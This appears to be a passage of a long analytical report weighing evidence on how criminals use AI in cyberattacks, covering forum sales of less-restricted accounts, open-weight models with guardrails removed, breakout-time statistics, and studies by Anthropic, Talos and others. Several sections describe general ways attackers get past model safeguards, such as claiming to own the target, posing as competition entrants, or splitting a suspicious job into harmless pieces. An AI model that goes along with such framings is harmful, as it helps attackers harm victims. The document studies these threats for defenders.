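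Sellers of AI accounts offer either a discount or fewer restrictions. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) quotes an advertisement for Google accounts with a $250-a-month AI subscription, at $80 each. One of the sellers ReliaQuest found offered 80% off API keys, which are codes that let a program use a model. If a key is stolen, its owner pays for the attacker's use.

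The same seller also offered the kind of account that AI developers reserve for vetted security teams, whose legitimate work would otherwise trigger the guardrails. The seller raised the price from $140 to $600, citing "high demand". Several forum users had asked how to get such accounts, so there was some demand, but a fraudster with no accounts to sell could also have raised the price.

One seller, who claimed two years of experience, priced custom-built AI tools at $1,500 to more than $8,000. Dupont and colleagues found a forum user offering $120 an hour for help choosing and setting up AI models. At that rate, $1,500 buys about 12 hours of work and $8,000 about 67. That is enough time to connect an existing model to a messaging app or a telephone line, but far too little to develop a capable new one.

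Some criminals hire people instead of buying a product. According to ReliaQuest, one user who wanted an AI call centre received many offers of help. Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports that offers to hire or partner with AI specialists have increased since January 2026. Forum members who already recruited programmers and fraudsters began advertising for people good at writing prompts.

### Sellers who cheat their customers

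Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, tried to get access to FraudGPT, another criminal chatbot. After a long negotiation, the seller supplied a username and password that didn't work, then asked for cryptocurrency in return for software to break through FraudGPT's login page. The researchers concluded that there was no working product, and several other people had lost money in the same way.

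Such fraud seems to be common. Dupont and colleagues counted 27 criminal AI products in 50 forum discussions, but 21 of the products came up only once or twice. They judged that a significant share of tools made for crime were of little value or outright scams. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) saw a notable increase in 2026 in scammers pretending to resell access to Claude. Sophos' *Laughter in the dark* describes criminals cheating each other on several forums, and some victims trying to cheat the people who had cheated them. Buyers can't go to the police, although some forums settle disputes.

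Sellers also use claims about AI to promote their products. Sophos found a forum administrator describing a tool for disguising malware and claiming to have refined it with Anthropic's Claude Code. The post was almost identical to one that someone else had published on X the day before. Other sellers distance their products from AI. One in the study by Dupont and colleagues assured buyers that a program was not AI-generated rubbish.

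ReliaQuest's press release, *AI is making existing cyberattacks faster, cheaper and harder to detect* (2026), calls this a "thriving marketplace". The advertisements are good evidence that many people want to sell AI tools and that some want to buy them, but they aren't evidence that many customers are satisfied.

### Why attackers adapt existing models

Building a capable model takes expertise, computing power and money that few criminals have. In one thread ReliaQuest read, a user asked why nobody had made a good "AI hacker". Others replied that it would need to keep track of far more information than current models can hold, would still make things up, and would cost more than most criminals could afford. In the study by Dupont and colleagues, a user asked about training a malware-writing model on one high-end gaming graphics card. Another user estimated that it would take months to years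 and that the result would suit only a narrow purpose.

There is also little to gain from a criminal chatbot. Hughes and colleagues report that the supposed developers of one told forum members that anyone could get equal or better results from ChatGPT by bypassing its guardrails. Much criminal work doesn't require bypassing guardrails at all. Models will readily help with a website, a database or an error message, because the request looks the same whether or not the project is legal.

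For requests that a model would refuse, attackers have to choose between capability and control. Frontier models do better work, but they may stop halfway through a task, and the developer can close the account or report its owner. Experienced forum members warn each other that the companies read what users type. An open-weight model on the attacker's own computer is private, and nobody can withdraw it or tighten its guardrails, so a way around them that works today will still work next year. But these models are usually weaker, and the better ones need expensive hardware. One user on the forums that Dupont and colleagues studied wrote that a home set-up would never have even 1% of a commercial model's speed and power. That was an exaggeration, but others made the same complaint.

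Researchers disagree about which kind of model attackers prefer. ReliaQuest sees a shift to open-weight models with few or no guardrails, because these models are more predictable. Hughes and colleagues found that many forum members began using Claude for coding from January 2026. Both could be right if attackers use a frontier model for ordinary programming and switch to an open-weight model when the frontier model refuses a request.

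### Whether guardrails still help

ReliaQuest argues that imperfect guardrails can still be useful. If they push attackers from the most capable models to weaker ones, the attackers will do worse work. This is true only if guardrails are a real obstacle and the alternatives are noticeably weaker.

There is good evidence that guardrails are an obstacle. Hughes and colleagues found that from late 2024 forum members struggled to get round the guardrails of mainstream models, and that most methods stopped working within a week. In 2026 the methods were becoming more elaborate. The researchers also suggest that the price of getting round guardrails could be used to measure their strength. They had in mind services that make sexualised images of real women, but the reasoning also applies to accounts. Few people would pay $500 for a less restricted account if they could easily get the same help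 from an ordinary one. A forum user in ReliaQuest's study complained that Anthropic's Fable 5 was smarter than the alternatives but useless to attackers who couldn't bypass its restrictions.

It is less clear that the alternatives are much weaker. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, on hacking tasks. On short tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On longer exercises in simulated networks, it matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025. That put it four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

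The gap in general ability may be a little larger. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind across five subjects.

Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest frontier models. In Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Kimi K3 recovered from failed attempts in long sessions more reliably than GLM-5.2. It also solved some tasks in a test on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025.

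Neither model's guardrails were much of an obstacle. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Kimi K3 helped to develop exploits without refusing, and that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI. Users can also download models with the guardrails already removed. In July 2026, the security company ThreatDown found more than 6,000 of these on one public site, with over 22 million downloads in 30 days. Most people who downloaded them were probably not criminals, since researchers, hobbyists and writers also dislike refusals.

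Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* concludes from this kind of progress that restricting frontier models no longer keeps dangerous abilities from attackers. That's true for many attacks. An attacker who wants a phishing email in good French loses almost nothing by using a model from last year. Even the attacker in Sophos's STAC6994 case, who had a team of AI agents test malware, used Opus 4.5. GLM-5.2 matched that model in AISI's longer exercises about a month later.

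A delay of several months still matters for the hardest work, such as finding unknown flaws in software, because defenders can use the better model first and fix what it finds. The delay is probably longer for most criminals than AISI's figure suggests, because AISI tested the best open-weight model it could find, while forum members often recommend smaller ones that run on a home computer. Running the strongest open-weight models usually means renting hardware, which gives up some of the privacy that made these models attractive. ReliaQuest's argument therefore holds for difficult tasks, though for a shorter time than in 2025, and is weak for routine fraud.

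### How far talk matches use

Estimates of how much criminals discuss AI differ enormously. *AI-driven cybercrime surges at scale, Flashpoint warns* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the security company Flashpoint counted more than 22 million illicit discussions involving criminal AI tools in the first half of 2026. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) found 1,102 posts and comments that mentioned AI over eight years in nine fraud communities on Dread, a large English-language dark-web forum.

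The two counts are easier to reconcile as shares. Sundriyal and colleagues found that 0.30% of the 373,024 posts and comments they read mentioned AI. Lagonsin's account doesn't include a total for Flashpoint's number. Flare, the company that supplied data to Dupont and colleagues, reported more than 240 million messages from criminal channels on Telegram, a messaging app, in November 2025. If Flashpoint collects messages at a similar rate, 22 million in six months would be less than 2% of them. Channels like these also carry the same advertisements repeatedly.

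The hacking community on Dread produced 62% of the forum's mentions of AI, but only about 1% of that community's posts and comments mentioned it. That figure is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that AI "saturates" the communities where members share knowledge. The community devoted to attacking banks had three mentions and the one for money laundering had five, compared with about 19 and 33 if they had matched the forum-wide rate. Criminals may have found little use for AI in these activities, or they may discuss it in private once money is involved. The search would also have missed anyone who used AI without naming it.

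Dupont and colleagues read 163 threads from 21 forums, dated January to July 2025, and concluded that criminals were still experimenting with AI out of curiosity. Almost a third of the threads showed advanced technical skill, so the sample wasn't limited to beginners.

Hughes and colleagues collected a much larger set of 97,895 threads that touched on AI, from November 2022 to December 2025, and analysed about 3,200 of them closely. They found that forum members used AI mainly in small money-making schemes, such as filling websites with AI-written articles to earn advertising revenue, selling AI-written e-books, and keeping up conversations with victims of romance fraud. AI helped beginners little with hacking, because they couldn't tell when the model's code was wrong and could already get working scripts from other members. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using AI to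 discover a new software flaw.

They then added data up to July 2026. By then AI-assisted coding had become normal on many forums, but it hadn't made most members rich. People repeatedly announced that they had finished a program with AI, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Some fraudsters supplemented their income with low-paid manual work.

Sophos' *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train yet*, a follow-up to its November 2023 study of the forums, found only three new criminal chatbots in a year and described many attackers as still focused on "business as usual". In 2026 Sophos saw much more interest in AI, along with fears that it would take work from malware writers, but still found only a limited number of criminals using it for deception.

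ReliaQuest's description of attackers who treat AI as "operational infrastructure" goes further than the findings of any of these studies. Timing may explain part of the difference, because Dupont and colleagues' data ended almost a year before ReliaQuest's report. ReliaQuest also looked for posts about AI, which makes AI seem more important than it is to the average forum member. Hughes and colleagues noticed this effect when they used a language model to pick out relevant threads. The selection gave what they called a "wholly misleading" picture of what members were doing until they added random samples.

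Forums can also make AI seem less important than it is. Successful criminals have reason to keep quiet, and the most organised groups may not use open forums at all. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI were making a big difference, somebody would be selling tools or guides based on it, and they found no serious malware or tools for sale that contained a language model. That was a fair argument in December 2025, but two months later EvilTokens' sellers began advertising their phishing service, which had an AI assistant for reading stolen mail. Forum talk is a reasonable guide to what ordinary members do, but a poor guide to the best-organised attackers. It also can't show how much AI improves anyone's work, which takes a measured comparison.

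### Whether attacks have become cheaper

ReliaQuest's subtitle begins with "Cheaper", but ReliaQuest doesn't give the cost of any attack before and after AI. The forum prices are what attackers might pay for AI, but they don't include how much it saves them.

Millares (2026), in *Flashpoint*, reports that the average price of initial access, a way into an organisation's network that one criminal sells to another, fell by 69%, from $1,427 to $439. Millares presents the drop as part of AI's effect on the cost of crime. But Flashpoint also counted 7.4 million computers infected with malware in the first half of 2026, and a glut of stolen passwords would lower the price with or without AI. So would a shift towards selling access to smaller companies. The falling software prices that forum members described to each other in 2026 are slightly better evidence of AI's effect, because AI clearly writes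 code well.

A made-up example shows where savings are likely to matter. Suppose an attacker spends a fixed amount, F, on preparing a phishing campaign, and then v on each of N messages. If a proportion p of the messages succeed, then:

cost per success = (F + vN) / (pN)

Suppose each message costs v = $0.01 and succeeds with probability p = 0.1%. AI cuts the cost of preparation from $2,000 to $200.

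| Messages sent | Successes | Cost per success before AI | Cost per success with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | $210 | $30 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | $12 | $10.20 |

The attacker saves $1,800 in both campaigns. That is $180 per success in the small campaign, which could turn a loss into a profit, but only $1.80 in the large one, where the preparation cost was already spread over a thousand victims. Sending the messages costs $10 per success in both, and faster preparation does not reduce that.

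The saving therefore matters most for small, tailored campaigns, such as one aimed at a single company's suppliers or written in a language with few speakers. A criminal who sends millions of messages would gain more from AI that made the messages more convincing than from cheaper preparation. Doubling the success rate to 0.2%, with preparation still at $2,000, would halve the large campaign's cost per success from $12 to $6.

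The example also suggests why cheap AI products are more popular than custom ones. If each saved $1,800 per campaign, a $50 subscription would pay for itself in the first campaign, while an $8,000 custom tool would take five.

Real savings may be smaller than $1,800. Many attackers never spent $2,000 on preparation, because they used free scripts or rented a phishing kit. The formula also leaves out the work that follows a successful attack, such as moving the money. On Dread, posts about laundering drew more replies on average than posts about any other stage, which Sundriyal and colleagues attribute to the complexity of laundering. Hardly any of the laundering posts mentioned AI. If handling each victim cost another $100, AI would reduce the total cost per victim from $310 to $130 in the small campaign, and from $112 to $110.20 in the large one.

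ReliaQuest is probably right that AI makes attacks cheaper to build, especially for people who would otherwise have paid a translator, writer or programmer. There is only weak evidence that it makes a whole attack much cheaper, from the first message to receiving the money. Invoice fraud is the best candidate for such a saving, because an AI assistant that searches stolen mail reduces the cost of both preparation and each successful fraud.

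## Whether attacks have become faster and harder to detect

In its June report, ReliaQuest supports its claim about speed with individual cases, such as the web shell that ran its first command after 60 seconds. Figures covering many incidents are better evidence, and several security companies publish them every year.

According to ReliaQuest's *2026 Annual Cyber Threat Report* (2026), the average breakout time among its customers fell from 48 minutes in 2024 to 34 in 2025, a drop of 29%. Over the same period, the fastest breakout time fell from 27 minutes to 4, and the fastest data theft from 4 hours 29 minutes to 6 minutes.

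CrowdStrike (2026) defines breakout time in the same way but averages only attacks by criminal groups, leaving out government spies. Its average was also 48 minutes in 2024 and fell to 29 minutes in 2025. That is a 40% drop in time, compared with ReliaQuest's 29%. CrowdStrike reports the change as a 65% increase in speed, which isn't directly comparable with ReliaQuest's figure.

### Different clocks and different customers

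Palo Alto Networks timed a different part of an attack, from first access to data theft. Its *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), based on more than 750 major incidents, found that this took 72 minutes in "the fastest cases". These were the fastest quarter of intrusions, according to SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate* (2026). The equivalent figure a year earlier was 285 minutes.

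Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), an analysis of 661 cases, found that attackers took a median of 3.4 hours to first go after Active Directory, the Windows system that controls accounts and permissions across a network. That was 70% faster than the year before. By contrast, Huntress' *2026 Cyber Threat Report* (2026) found that attackers were taking longer to reach the ransom stage.

| Source | What it times | Earlier | Latest |
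|---|---|---|---|
| ReliaQuest | First access to second machine, average | 48 minutes | 34 minutes |
| CrowdStrike | The same, criminal groups only | 48 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Palo Alto Networks | First access to data theft, fastest quarter | 285 minutes | 72 minutes |
| Sophos | First access to Active Directory, median | About 11 hours (implied) | 3.4 hours |
| Huntress | Time to ransom, average | 17 hours | 20 hours |

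Huntress's figure doesn't contradict the others, because attackers could start very quickly and still take longer to lock the victim's systems. Huntress thinks they spend the extra hours staying hidden and copying data first.

The companies also see different victims. ReliaQuest works mainly for large organisations, while 84% of Sophos's cases came from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. The five-minute gap between ReliaQuest's average and CrowdStrike's therefore means little. Each company's year-to-year change is more informative, provided it keeps counting in the same way, which isn't guaranteed. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike's yearly threat-hunting study used to count only intrusions in which a person typed the commands and now includes automated attacks. A similar change to CrowdStrike's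 breakout figures would probably lower the average even if no attacker had become faster.

Most attacks are also much slower than the headline figures suggest. In Sophos's cases, data theft came about 79 hours after the attack began.

Breakout times were falling long before 2025. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) gives the average in CrowdStrike's 2018 report as 1 hour 58 minutes. The average then fell by about 12% a year to 48 minutes in the 2025 report, so the 40% drop in the following year was unusually steep. Something probably changed in 2025, although a single year can be a fluke.

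### Why records are weak evidence

The fastest case of the year depends heavily on how many cases there were. Suppose that breakout times follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and very long ones are rare. If the average is μ minutes, the fastest of n independent incidents will on average take:

expected record = μ / n

If the average stayed at 48 minutes, the fastest of 12 incidents would take 48 / 12 = 4 minutes on average, the same as ReliaQuest's fastest time for 2025. If a company investigated twice as many incidents, its expected fastest time would halve even if no attacker got faster.

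The fastest time in a year also varies a lot by chance. With 12 incidents a year, it would be above 9 minutes in about one year out of ten, and below 25 seconds equally often.

Real breakout times don't fit this exponential model closely. Under the model, the fastest of 1,000 breakouts would take about three seconds on average, but attackers need longer than that to find a second machine. ReliaQuest's annual figures rest on thousands of incidents (Feminella and Keyes, 2026, *Speed Wins When Identity Fails*), but many of these never reach a second machine, so the number of breakouts ReliaQuest could time must be smaller than its total number of incidents.

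The 2024 record of 27 minutes is also odd. If ReliaQuest had timed just ten breakouts from an exponential distribution with an average of 48 minutes, the chance that all ten took at least 27 minutes would be about 0.4%. Either breakout times were unusually similar in 2024, or ReliaQuest could measure very few of them. Unusual data from 2024 may therefore explain as much of the drop from 27 minutes to 4 as faster attackers in 2025 do.

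The fastest breakout CrowdStrike recorded took 27 seconds. The company's chief executive, George Kurtz, originally called that machine speed, but Columbus reports that he took this back in September 2026 and described it as "human speed with better tools". By CrowdStrike's own account, then, an AI agent did not carry out the breakout. The fall from 285 to 72 minutes is much better evidence of a general change, because it is based on a quarter of Palo Alto Networks' incidents, or nearly 190 cases.

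### Whether AI caused the change

In its February announcement, ReliaQuest attributed the speed to AI and automation, saying that 80% of ransomware groups use AI, automation or both. That figure can't show how many intrusions involved AI, because it combines AI with automation and counts groups instead of attacks. ReliaQuest added that the fastest attacks were fully automated, using "scripts and legitimate tools", which doesn't require AI. Infosecurity Magazine nevertheless attributed the speed to AI in the headline of its article *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (2026).

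ReliaQuest's own researchers place more emphasis on how attackers got in. Feminella and Keyes write that in 47% of incidents the attackers had high privileges from the start, usually because they had obtained a powerful account. These attackers could skip the slow process of turning an ordinary account into an administrator's.

The average breakout time could fall without any intruder becoming faster if a larger share of them started with high privileges. In a made-up example, intruders with high privileges take 8 minutes to break out and everyone else takes 57. If the share starting with high privileges rises from 18% to 47%, the average falls from 48 minutes to 34, as ReliaQuest's did. But the share would have to rise a great deal in one year, so this is more likely to be part of the explanation than all of it.

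Identity weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and tokens, also played a material role in nearly 90% of Palo Alto Networks' investigations and were the root cause of 67% of Sophos's cases. Attackers who can sign in as an employee and download files have little need of AI to move quickly. CrowdStrike's (2026) summary of the 2026 threat-hunting study describes a criminal group that tricks employees by phone and, in one case, stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account.

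Criminals have also become better at working together. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Google's incident-response business, found that the median time between one group's break-in and a second group gaining access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, explains that the first group increasingly prepares the handover in advance by installing its partner's preferred malware or connection during the initial infection, instead of selling the access later.

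Scripts are another possible cause, since attackers have used them for decades and keep improving them. Better logging could also change the average measured breakout time, lengthening it if investigators find an earlier sign of the break-in or shortening it if they find an earlier move to a second machine.

There is more direct evidence that AI speeds up attackers' work, but most of it comes from 2026. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Columbus that human attackers issue dozens of commands an hour and AI agents about 1,500, although an agent can waste many of them. CrowdStrike had also recorded three times as many intrusions by AI agents in the second half of 2026 as in the first, even though the second half had not yet ended. According to Coker (2026), in *Microsoft*, Microsoft's annual report concludes that AI has cut the time needed to find passwords, spread through a network and steal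 data from days to minutes. Microsoft adds that none of these are new attack methods. Coker gives no average and no comparison with attackers who worked without AI.

An attack with AI agents isn't necessarily quick compared with the times in the table. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports a Unit 42 case in which agents helped an attacker breach a company's network in just under ten hours. Unit 42 compares this with weeks of work for a person. Yet the fastest quarter of the 2025 intrusions in its data reached data theft in 72 minutes. These times don't measure how much each attacker did, and the agents may have done far more.

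Investigators who looked for AI's effect in 2025, the year that the averages cover, found little. Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Sophos's incident responders saw one verified use of generative AI by an attacker, a deepfake video that the target reported before it did any harm.

The data therefore support the claim that the early stages of intrusions have become faster. They don't show that AI was the main reason in 2025. None of these companies has published a comparison of breakout times for attacks with and without AI, and stolen credentials and better-prepared partners explain at least as much of the increase in speed. AI probably had a larger effect in 2026, but the averages for that year aren't out yet.

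### How long attackers go unnoticed

Attackers appear to be staying hidden for longer, as they would if attacks had become harder to detect. In Mandiant's figures, the median time before discovery rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025.

Mandiant attributes the rise in median detection time to a change in who the attackers were. Espionage groups rose from 8% to 16% of the groups it observed, while financially motivated groups fell from 55% to 41%. Spies want to stay for months, and in espionage cases they went undetected for a median of 122 days. The median was the same for North Korean remote workers, who also depend on going unnoticed. A larger share of such cases raises the overall median even if each kind of attacker is as easy to find as before.

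Sophos's median was only three days. It was two days for customers whose systems Sophos monitors continuously and five for those handled by its incident-response teams, so the overall median also depends on which customers are in the sample.

Time undetected is a poor measure of stealth because it depends on the attacker's plans as well as their skill at hiding. A ransomware group that finishes in a day and then demands money has a short undetected time, even if the victim noticed nothing until the demand arrived. Sophos attributes its low median time undetected to both faster attackers and more alert defenders.

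One of Sophos's measurements does look worse for defenders. The time between an attacker's first attempt on Active Directory and detection rose by 16%. But attackers also reached Active Directory about eight hours sooner than the year before, so this time would have grown even if defenders detected them as quickly after the break-in as before.

Figures on who notices an attack first are more useful evidence. In 2025, 52% of the organisations in Mandiant's investigations found the first signs themselves, up from 43% in 2024. Outsiders such as the police or a security company told 34% of them, down from 43%. The attackers informed the remaining 14%, about the same share as the year before. Attackers may have become better at hiding, but if so, defenders' ability to detect them improved by more.

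### Scanners, readers and behaviour

"Harder to detect" can mean that a file gets past a scanner, that a message fools its reader, or that an intruder's actions go unnoticed, and the evidence differs for each.

AI makes it easier to get a file past a scanner that looks for known code. In *Three hours from a stolen token to full admin*, a commentary on Anthropic's September threat report, Saxton (2026) writes that attackers now rebuild malware as fast as defenders detect it. IBM, quoted in Cybersecurity Dive (2026), similarly warns that AI puts more strain on security teams that rely on "fixed rules, signatures or delayed analysis".

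ReliaQuest's largest example is BoaLoader, malware that posed as PDF editors and recipe apps. ReliaQuest says language models made its code look clean and legitimate, and that it got past email filters, test environments and some of the security software on victims' computers. It was involved in nearly 20% of ReliaQuest's incidents in 2025, although it appeared only in the later part of the year. If it emerged in July and incidents came at a steady rate, it would have been involved in about 40% of incidents in the second half.

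That would make BoaLoader very successful malware, but people also kept the programs because they seemed to do what they promised, so its success depended on more than how the code looked. ReliaQuest doesn't report how often scanners missed BoaLoader, or how often they missed similar malware written by people. Without both rates, nobody can tell how much the AI-written code helped.

Disguising files also matters less than it used to, because many attackers don't use malicious files. CrowdStrike found no malware in 82% of its detections in 2025. That figure is probably too high, since it leaves out any malware that CrowdStrike missed, but it fits the other companies' findings about stolen passwords.

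Sophos says people can no longer rely on bad grammar and spelling to recognise a phishing email, and must instead ask whether the request makes sense. The trials described earlier, in which AI-written emails did about as well as experts' emails, support this. Incident figures are less consistent. Email phishing fell from 14% to 6% of initial infections in Mandiant's investigations, but phishing rose from about 2% to 6% in Sophos's cases and from 7% to 23% in Microsoft's. These figures are shares of all attacks, so they also change when other entry methods become more or less common, and they don't measure how often people recognise a phishing email.

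An intruder's behaviour is harder to disguise, and AI agents can make it more conspicuous. In July 2026 an agent attacked a honeypot, a decoy system that Amazon runs to study attackers. According to Columbus, Amazon's head of security said the agent completed the attack in under 13 minutes and could respond in less than half a second, faster than a person could take in what was on the screen. That pace gives defenders a new clue to watch for. In September, AI agents ran most of an attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a non-profit staffed by volunteers. Detecting them took 19 minutes, and organising a response took longer.

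This advantage may not last, because companies are giving their own AI agents access to their systems. CrowdStrike found that activity by AI agents now gives its threat hunters 2.5 times as many leads to check as manual activity does. Much of the agents' activity is legitimate, which makes malicious activity harder to pick out even if attackers change nothing.

Many intruders go unnoticed for simpler reasons, such as scattered or missing logs. Palo Alto Networks often found afterwards that the victim's logs had contained the evidence, but staff had to piece it together from disconnected systems during the attack. In Sophos's cases, missing logs were the second most common problem of this kind, and some firewalls kept logs for only seven days or even 24 hours.

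The data support the claim that attacks are "harder to spot" for scanners that rely on known code and for people reading emails, though nobody has measured how much harder. The data don't support that claim for behavioural detection, at least where defenders log activity on their systems and check the logs.

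## What other studies of attackers' AI use found

ReliaQuest studies attacks from the victim's side, so its analysts can examine a phishing page or a web shell but almost never see what the attacker asked an AI model to do. An AI lab can read those requests but rarely learns the results. Experimenters can watch people work with and without AI, but only against practice targets. Researchers published all three kinds of study in 2026, and some of their disagreements arise because they had different evidence.

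### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic summarised what each account had done and matched the techniques in each summary to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. This gave 13,873 observations, about 17 per account, covering 482 techniques and all 14 attacker goals in the edition then in use.

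| What the account used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any method | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening security software | 54.9% |
| Moving to other machines in a network | 6.5% |

Most of this is preparation, which fits ReliaQuest's findings. Only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, which means spreading from one machine in a network to others. Guru and colleagues also saw relatively little use of AI against cloud systems or Active Directory, although intruders often attack both. Attackers may already have tools they trust for those steps.

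The categories record what a technique is for, not how far the attack had progressed when the attacker asked about it. Someone who has Claude write a password stealer can count under "collecting data" before they have a victim. So the 55.9% figure doesn't mean that more than half of these people had broken into someone's computer.

The accounts aren't a random sample of attackers either. Anthropic had to detect them first, and Guru and colleagues then kept only those with enough detail to map. That probably favours long projects over quick requests. A fraudster who asked for one phishing email would leave little to map, whereas 80% of the accounts in the study used Claude Code. The study also misses anyone who used another company's model or ran one on their own hardware, and it counts each account as one "actor" although a person can open several. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches includes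 some of the same data, so the two shouldn't count as separate evidence.

### The rise in risk scores

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 that combines the attacker's profile, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact. They added these components because multiplying them would give a score of zero whenever one was missing, even for a user who had built working malware but had no known victim. The drawback of adding is that the score measures how much an account should worry defenders and doesn't estimate whether an attack would succeed or how much damage it did.

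In the first six months, 33.5% of accounts scored medium risk or higher. In the second six months, 56.1% did.

Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. The first half of the year had about 0.50 medium-or-higher-risk accounts for every low-risk one, and the second half had about 1.28. For better detection to explain the whole rise, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times as good at catching and documenting the riskier accounts, relative to the others. That is a big improvement for six months, so some of the rise probably reflects a change in attackers' behaviour.

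The increase in riskier accounts may still be smaller than it sounds, because the figures count accounts that scored above a threshold. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, a rise of only about 6 points in the average would produce the same increase. The scoring also gives extra weight to accounts that use AI for lateral movement, stealing stored passwords and planting web shells, so "riskier accounts" and "deeper use of AI" are partly the same finding.

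Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the short announcement of the study, describes a shift from getting into networks to working inside them. It cites an 8.9% rise in account discovery (finding out which accounts exist on a system) and an 8.6% fall in phishing. If those are relative changes, every 100 cases of account discovery in the first half became about 109 in the second. The full study more accurately calls this "a subtle directional shift" and says that the concentration on early stages stayed stable all year.

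In Anthropic's study, attackers' technical sophistication had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of their risk score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation (0.28² ≈ 0.08). The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20. Anthropic concludes that AI now performs technical work for people who couldn't do it themselves. But these figures describe what people attempted with Claude, and Anthropic usually couldn't see how well those attempts went.

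### Logs from attackers' own machines

Talos could sometimes see both what attackers asked AI to do and what resulted. Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor record the user's requests on the user's computer, and attackers can be careless with their files. Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, released around the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, draws on a collection of these logs and the programs and results stored with them.

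Talos found that skill mattered a great deal. One user with little grasp of programming had a model write software for knocking websites offline by flooding them with traffic. The user apparently controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions that could send the traffic. The model wrote a basic version but then began refusing to help, and the user couldn't fix or extend the software alone. Another user, who may have been a legitimate security tester, had AI build a password-guessing tool. The log contains about 1.9 million guesses and no successful login.

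A more competent operator, probably a French speaker, used AI to turn published research on a flaw in web software into an automated system for stealing passwords and keys. Its target list held 9,180 servers, and Talos found files from 54 of them, or 0.6%. That low rate is workable for an automated system because it can try so many targets. Another part of the system had reached line 18 million of its list of addresses.

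This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's finding on skill. A beginner and an expert can ask for the same 16 techniques, but only the expert will notice when the answer is wrong. Anthropic's data are better evidence of what AI encourages people to try, while Talos' are better evidence of what they get out of it. But Talos chose its cases to illustrate the range of what it found, so they don't show how common each kind is.

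In one case, an attacker with AI assistants running on several servers took over badly protected file-sharing programs and used up to 582 machines to mine cryptocurrency. The logs show AI fixing login errors and doing other routine maintenance. Talos found no direct link between AI and the mining tools, but an investigator who found the assistants on the servers could easily have counted the case as an AI-powered attack.

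Talos also thinks guardrails gave little protection. Attackers usually got help by claiming to own the target or to be taking part in a hacking competition, or by splitting a suspicious job into harmless-looking pieces. The forum studies suggest a less pessimistic view, since forum members complained that their tricks soon stopped working. Logs of long projects would tend to come from people who got past the refusals, because those who gave up left less behind.

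### Red Canary's detections

Red Canary's *2026 Threat Detection Report* (2026) is often quoted for the opposing view that AI-powered threats are "an evolution in tooling, not a revolution in attack techniques". Red Canary, which monitors customers' systems for intruders, confirmed 110,000 threats, about 34,000 of them serious, at 1,700 organisations in 2025.

Red Canary's 110,000 detections are weaker evidence for ReliaQuest's main claim than their number suggests, because Red Canary says its ability to tell AI-powered threats from others is limited. It has "almost certainly" detected many threats that involved AI at some point, but it doesn't know which. Its section on AI therefore relies on investigations by Google and Anthropic. The judgement may well be right, but the detections don't test it directly.

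Red Canary's data do show that techniques change slowly. Over five years, at least one of the 10 most common techniques appeared in 46% of its detections, and at least one of the top 20 in 63%. This stability is partly a result of Red Canary's method, because it writes its detection rules to find techniques in MITRE's catalogue and so mostly finds those. It acknowledges that when an unexpected technique enters the top 30, it is almost always because its analysts have started looking somewhere new.

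Red Canary also concentrates on catching intruders before they can do much, so it has less to report about how attackers use AI later in an intrusion.

### Research around Black Hat

Virtualization Review's *Black Hat USA 2026 Research Roundup* (2026) gathers the main studies that companies released around the August conference and finds that AI is speeding up familiar attacks, not replacing them. Attackers got in by phishing in more than half of Talos' second-quarter incident-response cases, up from about a third the quarter before. BeyondTrust, which sells controls on powerful accounts, found that 75% of its completed investigations involved identity or privilege. Those investigations were research projects, many into weaknesses that attackers may not have exploited, so the figure isn't a share of real attacks.

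Unit 42 described a Chinese-speaking attacker who used AI to look for targets with any of seven software flaws but exploited the flaws by hand. The campaign didn't fully compromise its intended targets. Some targets' configuration blocked the exploit, and OpenAI's safeguards rejected requests that broke the company's rules. The case is a fairly clear example of the division of labour that ReliaQuest describes, in which AI does the early work and a person takes over.

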